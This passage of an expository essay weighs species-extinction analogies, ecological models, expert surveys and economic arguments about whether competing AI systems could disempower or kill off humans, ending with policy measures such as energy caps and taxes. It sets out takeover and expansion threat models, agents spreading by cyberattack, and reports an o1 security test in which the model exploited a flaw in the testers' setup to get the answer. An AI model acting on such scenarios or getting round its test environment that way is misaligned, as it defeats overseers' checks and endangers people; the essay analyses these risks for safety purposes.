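The range is wide because the rows measure different things. The top rows cover the animals humans harmed most, while the averages treat humans as one capable species among many. There are eight species of great ape, counting humans, and the other seven are not known to have driven anything extinct, so Freitas-Groff divided the human figure by eight. Introduced mammals are in the class because they bring new abilities to an ecosystem, even if they are no more intelligent than the animals already there. The plant-eaters among them had no measured effect on bird extinctions, which puts the bottom of the range at zero.

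Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. One assumption was that AI would act no faster than a biological species, which would make fifty years too short for a human-like effect. The other was that speed depends on computation, and that AI could do as much computing in fifty years as all earlier humans did. The final estimates combine both assumptions.

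Figures that largely repeated each other got less weight, and some that seemed especially relevant got more. The weighted average for the first fifty years was 6.69%. The weighted geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to a few large values, was 0.524%. A more detailed passage later in the document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for what appear to be the same quantities.

Three of the rows show why the two averages differ so much. The ordinary average of 50%, 6.3% and 0.11% is about 19%, and most of that comes from the 50%. The geometric mean, calculated from the odds as Freitas-Groff did, is about 4%. The ordinary average makes more sense for someone who doesn't know which comparison is right. If there is a one-in-three chance that AI will affect humans as humans affected large animals, that possibility alone adds nearly 17 percentage points, however small the other figures are.

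Dividing by the number of apes or primates is the most questionable step. It makes sense if we have no idea whether AI will be more like a human or a gorilla. But AI systems that could run their own economy and cover farmland with solar panels would already have shown that they were more like humans, so the undivided figures are the right ones for predicting what such systems would do.

Those figures may still be too high, because large animals suffered unusually heavy losses. Among mammals of all sizes, only about 6% of species are known to have died out in the last 126,000 years. Humans count as large animals, which biologists often define as those above about 44 kg, but in range and numbers they resemble the species that survived. Because humans are not a typical species, their chance of extinction may differ from the percentage of species lost, which is the chance for a species picked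 at random.

Across the reference classes, Freitas-Groff put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of roughly 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. AI's expected share of the resources now available to humans was much larger, averaging about 16–26%. This fits the record of other species, in which loss of control is far more common than extinction. But the resource estimate comes mainly from comparisons with governments, companies and technologies, and AI control of resources could in principle leave people better off. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and advises readers to adjust the results.

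### Whether other human species are a better comparison

Bengio and colleagues noted that developers design AI systems to fill the human niche. For this reason, some people think extinct human species are a closer parallel than mammoths. *Homo sapiens* is the only survivor of a genus that has included perhaps 18 species. A comment on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* argues that our ancestors outcompeted and eliminated all the other large-brained, upright apes, and that advanced AI could do the same to us.

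Most of those species died out too early for modern humans to have harmed them, and a changing climate may explain many of the losses. Neanderthals are the most likely victims of modern humans. The case is weaker for *Homo floresiensis*, a very small-bodied species from the Indonesian island of Flores. If one of the 18 species was a victim, the rate would be about 6%, close to the average for other animals. Freitas-Groff considered the true rate too uncertain to include.

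The 6% figure is misleadingly low, though, because it counts species that *Homo sapiens* never met. Our species probably shared the world with about half a dozen others, and none survives. If modern humans eliminated only the Neanderthals, the rate among those species is about one in six. If they eliminated them all, it is 100%. The Neanderthals also partly merged with modern humans, and most people outside Africa get around 1–2% of their DNA from them. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for people and machines.

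Humans and AI systems also have fewer needs in common than two similar species do. According to a principle in ecology, two species that need the same things cannot live together indefinitely, though Freitas-Groff notes that this principle seems to have little empirical support. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same animals and sheltered in the same caves. AI systems could take over people's jobs without needing their food, but would compete with them directly for wages and for some land and energy. The Neanderthal comparison therefore fits a loss of economic power better than starvation.

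### Whether intelligence causes extinction

The comparison with other species often comes with a claim about intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, humans control what happens to other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities, and humans will lose control of the future if AI becomes superior to them in the same way.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also lists objections to explaining human dominance by intelligence. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them, as in Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice. "Cognitive ability" is so broad that it is unclear which abilities matter, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone but has no power. Human dominance may also come from culture, the knowledge and tools that people share and pass on, rather than from individual brains. This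 last objection corrects the explanation but isn't very reassuring, because AI systems can copy what one of them has learned to millions of others.

The most detailed objection is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, where four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in 2023 that intelligence does not decide which species survive. Their main example is from the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants. The researchers also argued that natural selection often favours cooperation between species.

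Richards and colleagues say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. It relies on people for energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and it needs people to build its data centres. They argue that a superintelligent system would see that it depended on people and would want to preserve them. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step towards such automation.

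Critics answer that this situation is temporary. Companies and governments have strong reasons to automate those industries and put AI in charge of them, because their rivals will. The critics accept that intelligence has rarely decided which species went extinct, but they think that is because species usually differed little in intelligence. Humans are the exception, with an advantage large enough to give them power over the survival of nearly every large species.

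The critics are right that dependence on people may not last, though they can't say when it will end. The Devonian example is good evidence against treating intelligence as the cause of extinctions, but it makes the side-effects model more plausible. The plants spread without plans or hostility, and other species died from the changes that followed. If that can happen without intelligence, a threat model based on expansion only has to assume that AI systems are productive and hard to stop, not that they are brilliant.

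The idea of checkpoints is the most useful part of the essay because it makes the disagreement testable. If people keep control of mines, power stations and chip factories, they can halt the expansion. But a checkpoint works only if somebody is willing to stop there, and each step towards full automation would probably make money for whoever took it.

### What humans can do that other species could not

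The most obvious difference, as Carlsmith pointed out, is that people can shape the AI systems they build. Freitas-Groff also gives this as a reason rates from the animal record might be too high for humans.

People can also foresee threats, as the Xerces blue could not when San Francisco covered its dunes. They have been writing about the dangers of competing machines for decades, and they have acted on similar warnings before. In 1987, only 13 years after chemists identified the danger, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were available. Slowing the growth of AI would cost the countries and companies involved far more, so a closer precedent is probably climate change, where people have responded to decades of accurate warnings by slowing the damage but have not stopped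 it.

Organisation may be the most important difference between humans and other animals, which can't pass laws, go on strike or sign treaties. The earlier steps of the threat model threaten this advantage more directly than any other. People who had lost their economic importance and their influence over governments could still talk to each other, but they would have no other form of organisation.

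Other differences make the animal record look too reassuring. People breathe the same air as other mammals and can live in many of the same temperatures, so keeping the Earth habitable for themselves has kept it habitable for thousands of other species. Machines would have less reason to keep it that way. They might also spread much faster than people did. Machines' absolute level of ability could matter as well as how far it exceeds people's, which is why Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking that the rates from other species are too low.

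### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer's 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, explains what they found when they looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

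Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. There are too few weapons to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Disease is more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought that a combination of engineered germs could come close to killing everyone it reached. To cause extinction, AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

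Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to adopt it as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human support. Vermeer thinks this would be very hard but not impossible.

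Vermeer's team studied only deliberate attempts to cause human extinction, and Vermeer writes that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. This is evidence against extinction through side effects, because if a determined enemy would struggle to kill the last communities, an industry that wasn't trying to would be even less likely to reach them all. But the team did not study a machine economy that keeps growing for decades. Such an economy would not need extinction as a goal, and it could expand openly.

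The gas scenario shows how growth could matter. Chip factories already release small amounts of some of the longest-lived industrial greenhouse gases. Industries worldwide emit roughly 30,000 tonnes of these gases a year. At that rate, releasing 300 million tonnes would take 10,000 years, but if emissions grew by 15% a year, it would take about 52. The climate would become dangerous long before those 52 years ended, which would warn people of the problem. If they still had power, they could have factories destroy most of these gases before they escape, which is already possible.

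The standard of complete extinction also limits what the study can show, because the team deliberately ignored societal collapse and any catastrophe that left survivors. Its findings are therefore compatible with the loss of most of humanity, or with permanent disempowerment, and do little to weaken the last step of the threat model.

### Measuring the danger with ecological models

Even if past extinctions are an imperfect guide, ecologists' models of living populations may still help. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists use such models to work out, for example, whether a new species will spread or an ecosystem will recover from a disturbance. This approach suits the side-effects model because population models can describe growth and interaction without anyone knowing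 what the members of the population want.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that acquire resources through cyberattacks. Agents that succeed add to the population, and defences remove some. If agents become more capable by working together, then above a critical population size, additions exceed losses and the population grows rapidly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a population of *N* agents grows by 0.05% × *N* a day before losses, and that defenders shut down 10% of the agents each day. Gains and losses balance at 200 agents. A group of 150 gains 7.5% a day and loses 10%, so it dies out, while a group of 300 gains 15% and keeps growing. Conservationists see the same kind of threshold in animals that hunt or defend themselves in groups, which can die out once too few are left.

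A threshold like this would make experience with small groups of agents a misleading guide to larger ones. A hundred small groups could all fade away harmlessly, and a slightly larger one could then spread. *Ecology of AI Agents* presents its theory as a simple framework, not a source of precise predictions, so the size of any real threshold is unknown.

### How experts rank competition and environmental harm

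In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts went through three rounds in late 2025. For most questions, each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

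Competition ranked among the five most severe risks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures, and about 7% if they took practical, affordable ones. Environmental harm was not among the top five, but the experts gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with such measures. That matched the two highest figures, which were for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

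This could mean the experts thought a race between developers would be easier to restrain than the environmental damage. But different people rated the two risks, and only 34 of the 272 had expertise in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues also warn that risks rated higher at the start had more room to fall. Experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than other experts.

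The definitions fit the threat model only loosely. "Competition" meant AI developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems, not AI systems competing for land and energy. "Environmental harm" meant damage from building and running AI, such as data centres' energy use. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and humanity could absorb a financial loss of that size without losing control of anything.

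A separate category, "multi-agent risks", comes closer to competition among AI systems. It covers conflict and collusion between them, failures that spread from one to another, and selection pressures. It was not among the five most severe risks, and the experts gave it a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took practical measures. A five-year forecast would miss most of the expansion that the threat model describes, which could take decades.

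## Reasons AI systems might spare humans

AI systems might spare humans because they need people, which is why cattle survived human expansion, or because they care about people, which is why the Guam kingfisher survived. They might also spare humans because doing so required almost no resources, because they benefited from trading with people, or because rival systems restrained each other. Much of the debate is about a single superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, and doesn't settle what several competing ones would do.

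### The cost of sparing humans

The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and lose almost no energy, so even slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that a superintelligence would need a reason to spare Earth's sunlight, even though it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because the sum is small. A superintelligence with no interest in people would likewise lose a little by letting sunlight reach Earth and gain nothing. If it did care about people, it wouldn't need a whole solar system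 to provide for them. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts altogether, which is a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, disputed the analogy. One objection was that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so expecting some generosity from him would have been right. Another was that people would be asking to keep something they already have. One reader compared this to a founder whose company earned $77 a year until a billionaire took it over, and who now asks for $77 a year as a pension. Another reader thought humans would be only one of many claimants, along with every earlier generation of AI. Someone replied that humans are special at least in having created AI.

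Yudkowsky is right about a system that doesn't care about people at all. Several of the critics accept this and mainly disagree about how likely such a system is. The figure of one part in 2.2 billion applies only to machines that already capture all of the Sun's energy. While AI systems are confined to the Earth, sparing people takes a far larger share of the available resources. At 0.2 hectares per person, cropland takes up about 12% of the land outside Antarctica. A single system could perhaps accept giving up that land, because if it later expanded into space and doubled in size every year, starting with 12% less would delay it by only about ten weeks.

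Competition makes it harder for an AI system to give up the resources needed to spare humanity. If sparing humanity takes a share *c* of all resources, and *n* AI systems hold those resources equally, a system that provides the whole amount alone gives up a share *nc* of what it has.

| What people keep | Cost to a single system | Cost to one of ten, acting alone | Cost to one of a thousand, acting alone |
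|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, once machines use the whole Sun | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 1 part in 220 million | 1 part in 2.2 million |
| Their cropland, while machines use only the Earth | 12% | 120%, which is impossible | Impossible |

If ten systems shared the burden of sparing cropland, each would give up 12%, but each would do better by leaving the others to spare it. Greenblatt's estimates of human deaths allow for AI systems caring slightly about people, but he made an exception for an industrial race for this reason. Slight concern is therefore most reliable as a protection at a late stage, and people might not survive until then.

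One reader of Yudkowsky's post distinguished between caring a little about people and caring enough to save them. An AI system that would spend a dollar on someone's survival might leave a habitable planet alone, but it wouldn't build that person a sealed home with its own air and food. If a single careless rival ruined the air, saving people could cost more than all the other systems were willing to spend.

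### Whether AI systems would care

Christiano thinks AI systems could well care about people a little. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures, and a civilisation that controlled a star might need to spend only a trillionth of its resources to spare humans. Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent beings, so it would be surprising if AI systems were a million times less kind. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, so the systems have at least as many chances to pick up kindness as evolution gave us.

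Soares answers that a system can care about weaker creatures in many ways, most of which would not leave people alive and well. For example, it might grant everyone's wishes and let most people ruin themselves with careless ones. A reader in the LessWrong discussion added that if AI systems pick up traces of human kindness, they could also pick up traces of human cruelty.

People's concern for other species shows that such caring can be selective. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* (Ladle, Alves-Martins and colleagues, 2023) describes how conservationists favour charismatic animals, mainly mammals and birds, over less familiar species that are just as threatened. In South Korea, web searches for threatened mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians were about ten times as common as searches for other threatened species. Plants with attractive flowers get more conservation money, whatever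 their risk of extinction.

Efforts to save species often work. The conservation scientist Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated that conservation prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions from 1993 to 2020. But these efforts usually start after people have taken most of the habitat, and they rarely give much of it back. If AI systems treated humans as people treat their favourite animals, humanity would probably survive, but in reduced numbers and with AI systems in charge.

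Interest in a species can also lead people to wipe it out. Collectors often pay more for a species as it becomes rarer, which encourages people to hunt the last of it, a pattern ecologists call the anthropogenic Allee effect. In the open-access fishery described earlier, scarcity protected the last of the stock because boats stopped making money. But if the price doubles whenever the stock halves, a boat earns the same however few fish remain. As long as those earnings cover its costs, the fleet keeps fishing until none are left. The Chinese bahaba, a fish used in traditional medicine, is close to this case. Ladle and colleagues report that fishers catch only a few each year and make their living from other species while they look for more. It is hard to imagine AI systems collecting people in this way, but the bahaba shows that people can value a species without wanting to keep it alive.

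Competition would not easily eliminate a very small amount of concern for people. If one company reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year, and a rival of the same size spends a millionth of its profits on people, the first is only 0.0008% larger after 50 years. However, if AI systems spend a millionth of their money on land for people, people get about a millionth of the land, and in the earlier bidding example they needed 5%. A company that spent 5% of its profits on people would grow by 19% a year, like the slower company in the earlier example, and could survive where companies can keep what they own. But AI systems would have to spend 5% on average, so if only half of them spent that much and the rest spent nothing, people would get half of what they needed.

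### Trade

AI systems with no concern for human welfare might still gain by trading with people. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both benefit from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialise in its comparative advantage, meaning the goods it can produce by giving up less of other goods than the other country would.

Suppose that in a day an AI system can make 100 machine parts or do 20 repairs, and a person can make one part or do two repairs. The AI system is better at both jobs, but it could make five parts in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could make only half a part in the time they take to do one. If the AI system gives the person two parts for each repair, the person gets four parts a day instead of one. The AI system gives up those four parts but saves enough time to make ten.

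Any wage between one and ten parts a day makes both of them better off, but the person might not be able to live on it. If a day's food costs three parts, a wage of four is enough. If AI systems want the farmland and the price of a day's food rises to 12 parts, even the highest wage the AI system would pay is too low. That maximum also falls as the AI system gets better at repairs. Once it can do 100 repairs a day, two repairs are worth only two parts to it.

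Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, could push wages below what people need to live. When all workers are human, wages can't stay that low, because some workers would starve and employers would have to pay the rest more. With AI workers, wages could stay that low if the energy the AI runs on costs less than a human's food. Barnett guesses the chance of wages falling below that level is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

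The optimistic case rests on the scarcity of computing power. According to Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026), this forces machines to specialise, which leaves people with work that needs judgment, physical presence and improvisation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why this might not last. If machines did half of the essential work and people did the other half, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's stayed the same. The economy could then grow further only by using computers for both halves. People might keep jobs that growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, but the cost of computing would still cap their wages. Restrepo nevertheless expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. The model leaves out farmland, so food prices in it can't rise faster than wages.

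Sceptics often point to horses, whose work engines took over. The United States had about 20 million horses in the 1910s and 4.5 million in 1959. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that engines could replace horses almost completely, and that horses could neither use new technology nor own the engines. Humans can do both, at least for now.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) makes the more basic objection that Ricardo's theory applies only to parties that can refuse a deal and live on their own, because it compares trading with being left alone. Horses never had that choice. Europeans in the Americas could have profited from trade with the people already there, but they could often profit more by taking the land. The optimistic case therefore depends largely on property rights, and the theory of trade doesn't explain why a stronger party would respect them.

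*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that humans would trade with ants if we could talk to them. People who doubt that AI systems would bother to trade with humans sometimes point to the lack of trade with ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might work for around $5 a day in sugar. It could clean the floor of a small cafeteria or the insides of pipes, which people can hardly reach. AI systems can talk to humans, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not apply.

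Grace concedes that AI systems may eventually find humans less useful than we would find ants, since ants can do things that we can't, while AI systems might one day be able to do everything that humans can. But Grace argues that even a creature without useful skills can offer to get out of the way. We might put a plate of honey in the garden, for example, if the ants would leave the house in return. People could accept payment to leave land that AI systems wanted, which would be better than being killed for it, though they could sell each piece of land only once.

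Using human workers could also cost an AI system more than their work was worth. It might have to explain the job, wait for the human to finish, check the work and fix the mistakes, and no wage would be low enough to make up for that. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrated this by asking how much you would have to save before letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients.

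Competition between AI systems helps human workers by raising their wages. In the repair example, a system that paid four parts a day would lose its workers to one that paid five, so wages would rise towards the maximum of ten. But competition would not raise that maximum, and the same systems would also bid against each other for farmland.

### Dependence on human work

AI systems currently have a much stronger reason to keep people alive, because they rely on humans for energy and chips, as Richards and colleagues pointed out. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys components from thousands of suppliers.

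In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra says this dependence would end with self-sufficient AI, defined as AI systems with the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could carry on and repair whatever broke down. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that such systems could exist within five to ten years.

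People would probably help to build a fully automated economy. In an interview summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts at every task done remotely by computer in the early 2030s. These systems could then direct people to build robots, and one or two years later the robots could gather raw materials, do repairs and run chip factories. *The industrial explosion* also describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, and estimates that this could multiply physical output by ten within a few years. Robots would replace the workers in the next stage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

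These forecasts may well be too fast. Running a mine or a chip plant involves many small physical jobs, and without people, a supply chain stops if even one link still needs them. But AI systems might not have to be self-sufficient when people disappeared. Chips can run for years, so a system with enough robots and spare parts would only have to rebuild the missing industries before its chips wore out.

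The protection humans get from being needed for work might look strongest shortly before it ended. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expects wages to rise before they collapse. People who do the remaining tasks become more valuable until machines can do those too. High wages for electricians and robot technicians would therefore be poor evidence that AI systems would go on needing people.

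AI systems' need for human workers would protect only some people, even while it lasts. If AI systems needed ten million engineers and technicians, they would have a reason to keep those people healthy, along with anyone the workers insisted on keeping alive, but that reason would not extend to feeding the other eight billion people.

Competition tends to end AI systems' dependence on people sooner. A mining company saves money by automating its mines, and a chip maker by automating its plant. Until the last company automates, each can reasonably say that AI will still depend on people elsewhere. No single AI system has to be self-sufficient, because systems that run different industries can supply each other. In the coevolution model, people's help kept AI systems in check only while the systems could not recover from failures without it.

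### Rivalry as protection

Competition might itself protect people. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that humans would be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. Wu assumes that the systems have different goals and that none can destroy or control the others. Wu thinks this balance might last because resisting domination is usually easier than achieving it.

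If a single AI system ruled the world, human survival would depend entirely on what it chose to do. If there were several, rivals might resist one that tried to exterminate people if they thought it would gain more from this than they would. The systems might also be too busy with each other to attack humans, which would give people time to recover some strength. If some of the systems favoured people, humans could join them against the rest. Even well-meaning systems could correct one another, for example by stopping one that tried to make everyone happy by drugging them. Wu admits that people could still end up miserable, but would prefer some choice to none.

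Rivalry between stronger powers has sometimes protected weaker ones. Siam (now Thailand) stayed independent in the late nineteenth century partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it had to give up a lot of territory. In North America, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) played the same two empires off against each other for decades, then lost much of their bargaining power when Britain drove France out in 1763. Rivalry has even protected wildlife. North and South Korea have kept nearly everyone out of the strip between their armies since 1953, and rare cranes spend the winter there.

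These bystanders benefited because each rival wanted to deny something to the other, or because the bystanders had something to offer as allies. The same logic is a fairly good argument against expecting deliberate extermination, but a much weaker one against expecting harm from side effects, because a rival that wants to stop its enemy from gaining land has no similar reason to limit its own pollution. Wu's dissertation doesn't cover harm that all the systems cause together.

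Having more AI systems makes people safer if one friendly system is enough to save them, but puts them in more danger if one careless system is enough to ruin them. Suppose each system has an independent 30% chance of caring about humans. With five systems, the chance that at least one cares is about 83%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.24%. A single friendly system might be able to defend a region where people could live, but keeping the air breathable and the climate tolerable everywhere could require restraint from all five. If developers built the systems in similar ways, the systems would be more likely to be alike in whether they care about humans, and both probabilities would move towards 30%.

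Yudkowsky thinks even a single AI system would be unlikely to show restraint, because developers would not be satisfied with a restrained system. If OpenAI built an AI that lived in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would continue. Yudkowsky illustrates the persistence that developers reward with a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The server that o1 had to break into had failed to start, so the model used a flaw in the testers' own set-up to start a new copy of the server and got the answer from it.

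The example of the woods gives good reason to expect that some AI systems will be ambitious, and the ambitious ones would come to control most of the resources. But they might not each take everything they could. Rivals that all accepted the same limit would lose nothing relative to one another, and they might prefer this to a fight that would use up resources. Each would have to trust the others or be able to check on them. The limit would also have to leave enough for humans, and the rivals could just as easily agree to divide the farmland among themselves.

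*What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?* suggests that superintelligence might develop as many specialised agents, partly because signals take too long to cross the solar system for one mind to run everything. Humans might then live among them as one more kind of competitor, much as dozens of species of plankton share the same water and compete for light and a few nutrients. Simple theory predicts that the best competitor will eliminate the rest, so in 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this coexistence the paradox of the plankton. He proposed that the seasons and the water keep changing, so the advantage passes to another species before any one of them can win. Later ecologists added that predators and viruses attack whichever species becomes most common.

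Humans are poorly suited to surviving this way. Many plankton can double their numbers in about a day in good conditions, while human populations rarely grow by more than 4% a year. If the human population fell by 10% in each bad year, it would need nearly three good years to recover from each one. AI systems could multiply much faster and take the space first. Changing conditions also protect a species only if they sometimes favour it, and machines that controlled the environment might never let it become more suitable for people again. The diversity of plankton also doesn't make any particular species safe, since a lake can lose one species and still have many others.

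## Measures that could protect humans

People have saved many species from human expansion, usually without stopping that expansion. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies containing 665 trials of measures such as protecting land, restoring habitat and removing introduced species. Each study tracked wildlife over time and compared the results with what would have happened without the measure. This comparison can show that a measure helped a population even if the population still shrank. The trials spanned more than a century and covered ecosystems and genetic diversity as well as species, according to ASU News' *Study* (2024).

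Conservation helped in two-thirds of cases. Wildlife improved in about 45% of all cases and kept declining, but more slowly, in about 21%. Some measures backfired. For example, seahorses became scarcer in protected waters in Australia because the protection also helped the octopuses and other predators that eat them. The two-thirds figure may also overstate how often conservation works in general, since projects that can afford a careful comparison can probably also afford fences and rangers. Penny Langhammer told the University of Oxford (2024) that people also have to address the causes of the losses, such as unsustainable consumption and production.

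Protected areas were among the effective measures, but many cover land that was in little demand. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that most countries tend to protect high, steep land far from roads and cities. In Costa Rica, Kwaw Andam and colleagues compared protected forests with unprotected forests on similar land. They estimated that without protection people would have cleared only about 10% of the protected forest.

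Enforcement matters as well. In 2014, Graham Edgar and colleagues studied 87 marine protected areas and identified five features associated with success: a total ban on fishing, enforcement of the ban, a size of over 100 square kilometres, an age of more than ten years, and surrounding deep water or sand. Areas with four or five of these had far more large fish than fished waters did. But 59% of the areas had only one or two, and their wildlife was no different from that in waters open to fishing.

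In all these cases, people enforced the protection against other people. Elephants do not fund the rangers who guard them, and the vaquita could not influence Mexico's decision to shrink the gillnet ban. For humans living alongside an economy of AI systems, the enforcers could be human governments, AI systems that obey people, or AI systems that protect people for their own reasons. Governments can enforce protections today because AI companies need their permits, courts and power grids. Unlike other species, people can also write the rules before they need them, but those rules must stay in force even if AI systems become more powerful than people.

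| Measure | Link it would break | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on total energy and land use | From competition to unlimited expansion | The US cap on sulphur dioxide |
| A tax on side effects | From expansion to harm that costs the expander nothing | Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity |
| Land, energy and income reserved for people | From rising prices to people going without | Native American reservations, Alaska's oil dividend |
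| Agreements among developers or AI systems | From rivalry to a race | The ban on commercial whaling |

### Limits on total energy and land use

The most direct way to limit expansion is to cap it. The United States has capped emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, since 1995. Power companies had to hold a permit for every ton they released, and they could trade permits. Meters in the chimneys measured the gas, and the fine for each ton released without a permit was far higher than the price of a permit. Emissions from power stations fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, though cheaper low-sulphur coal and other regulations also contributed.

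A generous cap on the world's energy use could still keep people safe from waste heat. A cap of ten times present use would leave machines about nine times as much energy as the whole world uses now. By the formula given earlier, the heat would warm the Earth by about 0.12 °C, or somewhat more with feedbacks. Solar farms covering about 5 million square kilometres, a little over half the area of the Sahara, could supply that energy. Governments would need a separate rule about where the panels go, because putting them all on farmland would take up about a tenth of the world's supply.

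At 3% growth a year, energy use would take 78 years to reach this cap. If it doubled every year, it would reach the cap in a little over three years. At that point, every AI company would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption.

A cap in one country may also move the expansion elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power and land, and resumed approvals on a small scale in 2022. Many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. This shift protected Singapore from local harms such as strained water supplies, but it would do nothing about heat or greenhouse gases, which spread around the world.

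### Taxes on side effects

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed making people pay for the harm they cause to others. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm done by one more unit of an activity. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply the idea to AI. They also argue that a tax can move money to the people who bear AI's costs and fund the experts and inspectors that regulators lack.

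The open-access fishery shows how the tax works. When 16 boats are fishing, adding one more costs the others a total of about 4 a year. If the government charges each boat an annual tax of 4, running a boat costs 6 a year including the tax, which is what each boat earns when 16 are fishing. The number of boats therefore stops growing at 16 instead of 32, and the bystander species survives because it can withstand 20.

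If the price of fish doubles while the tax stays at 4, the fleet grows to 28 boats and the bystander dies out. To hold the fleet at 20, the government would have to double the tax to 8. A cap of 20 boats would work at either price, though permits would become more valuable and cheating more tempting. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between a tax and a cap depends on how suddenly the harm rises. A tax is safer when a little too much activity does only a little extra damage and the cost of cutting back is uncertain, while a cap is safer when there is a threshold that nobody should cross, as there is for a species' survival.

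Data centres are easy to tax in one respect, because utilities already meter their electricity and water. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio has dealt with a related harm without a tax. When utilities build lines and power stations for data centres that then use less power than planned, other customers can end up paying for them. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not.

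Taxing AI alone is difficult because it is unclear what counts as AI use. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether the electricity a search engine uses should count if the searches produce data that later trains a model. The distinction hardly matters for the threat model, since a hectare of farmland under solar panels grows no food whatever the panels power. A tax on all large users of land and energy would be simpler and harder to dodge, but it would also apply to steelworks and hospitals.

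The tax also has more serious problems. A company may treat it as a fee and continue the harmful activity, or move to a country with a lower tax. The government may spend the revenue in ways that don't help the people harmed. Setting the right rate also requires knowing the size of the harm, which is often difficult even for ordinary pollution.

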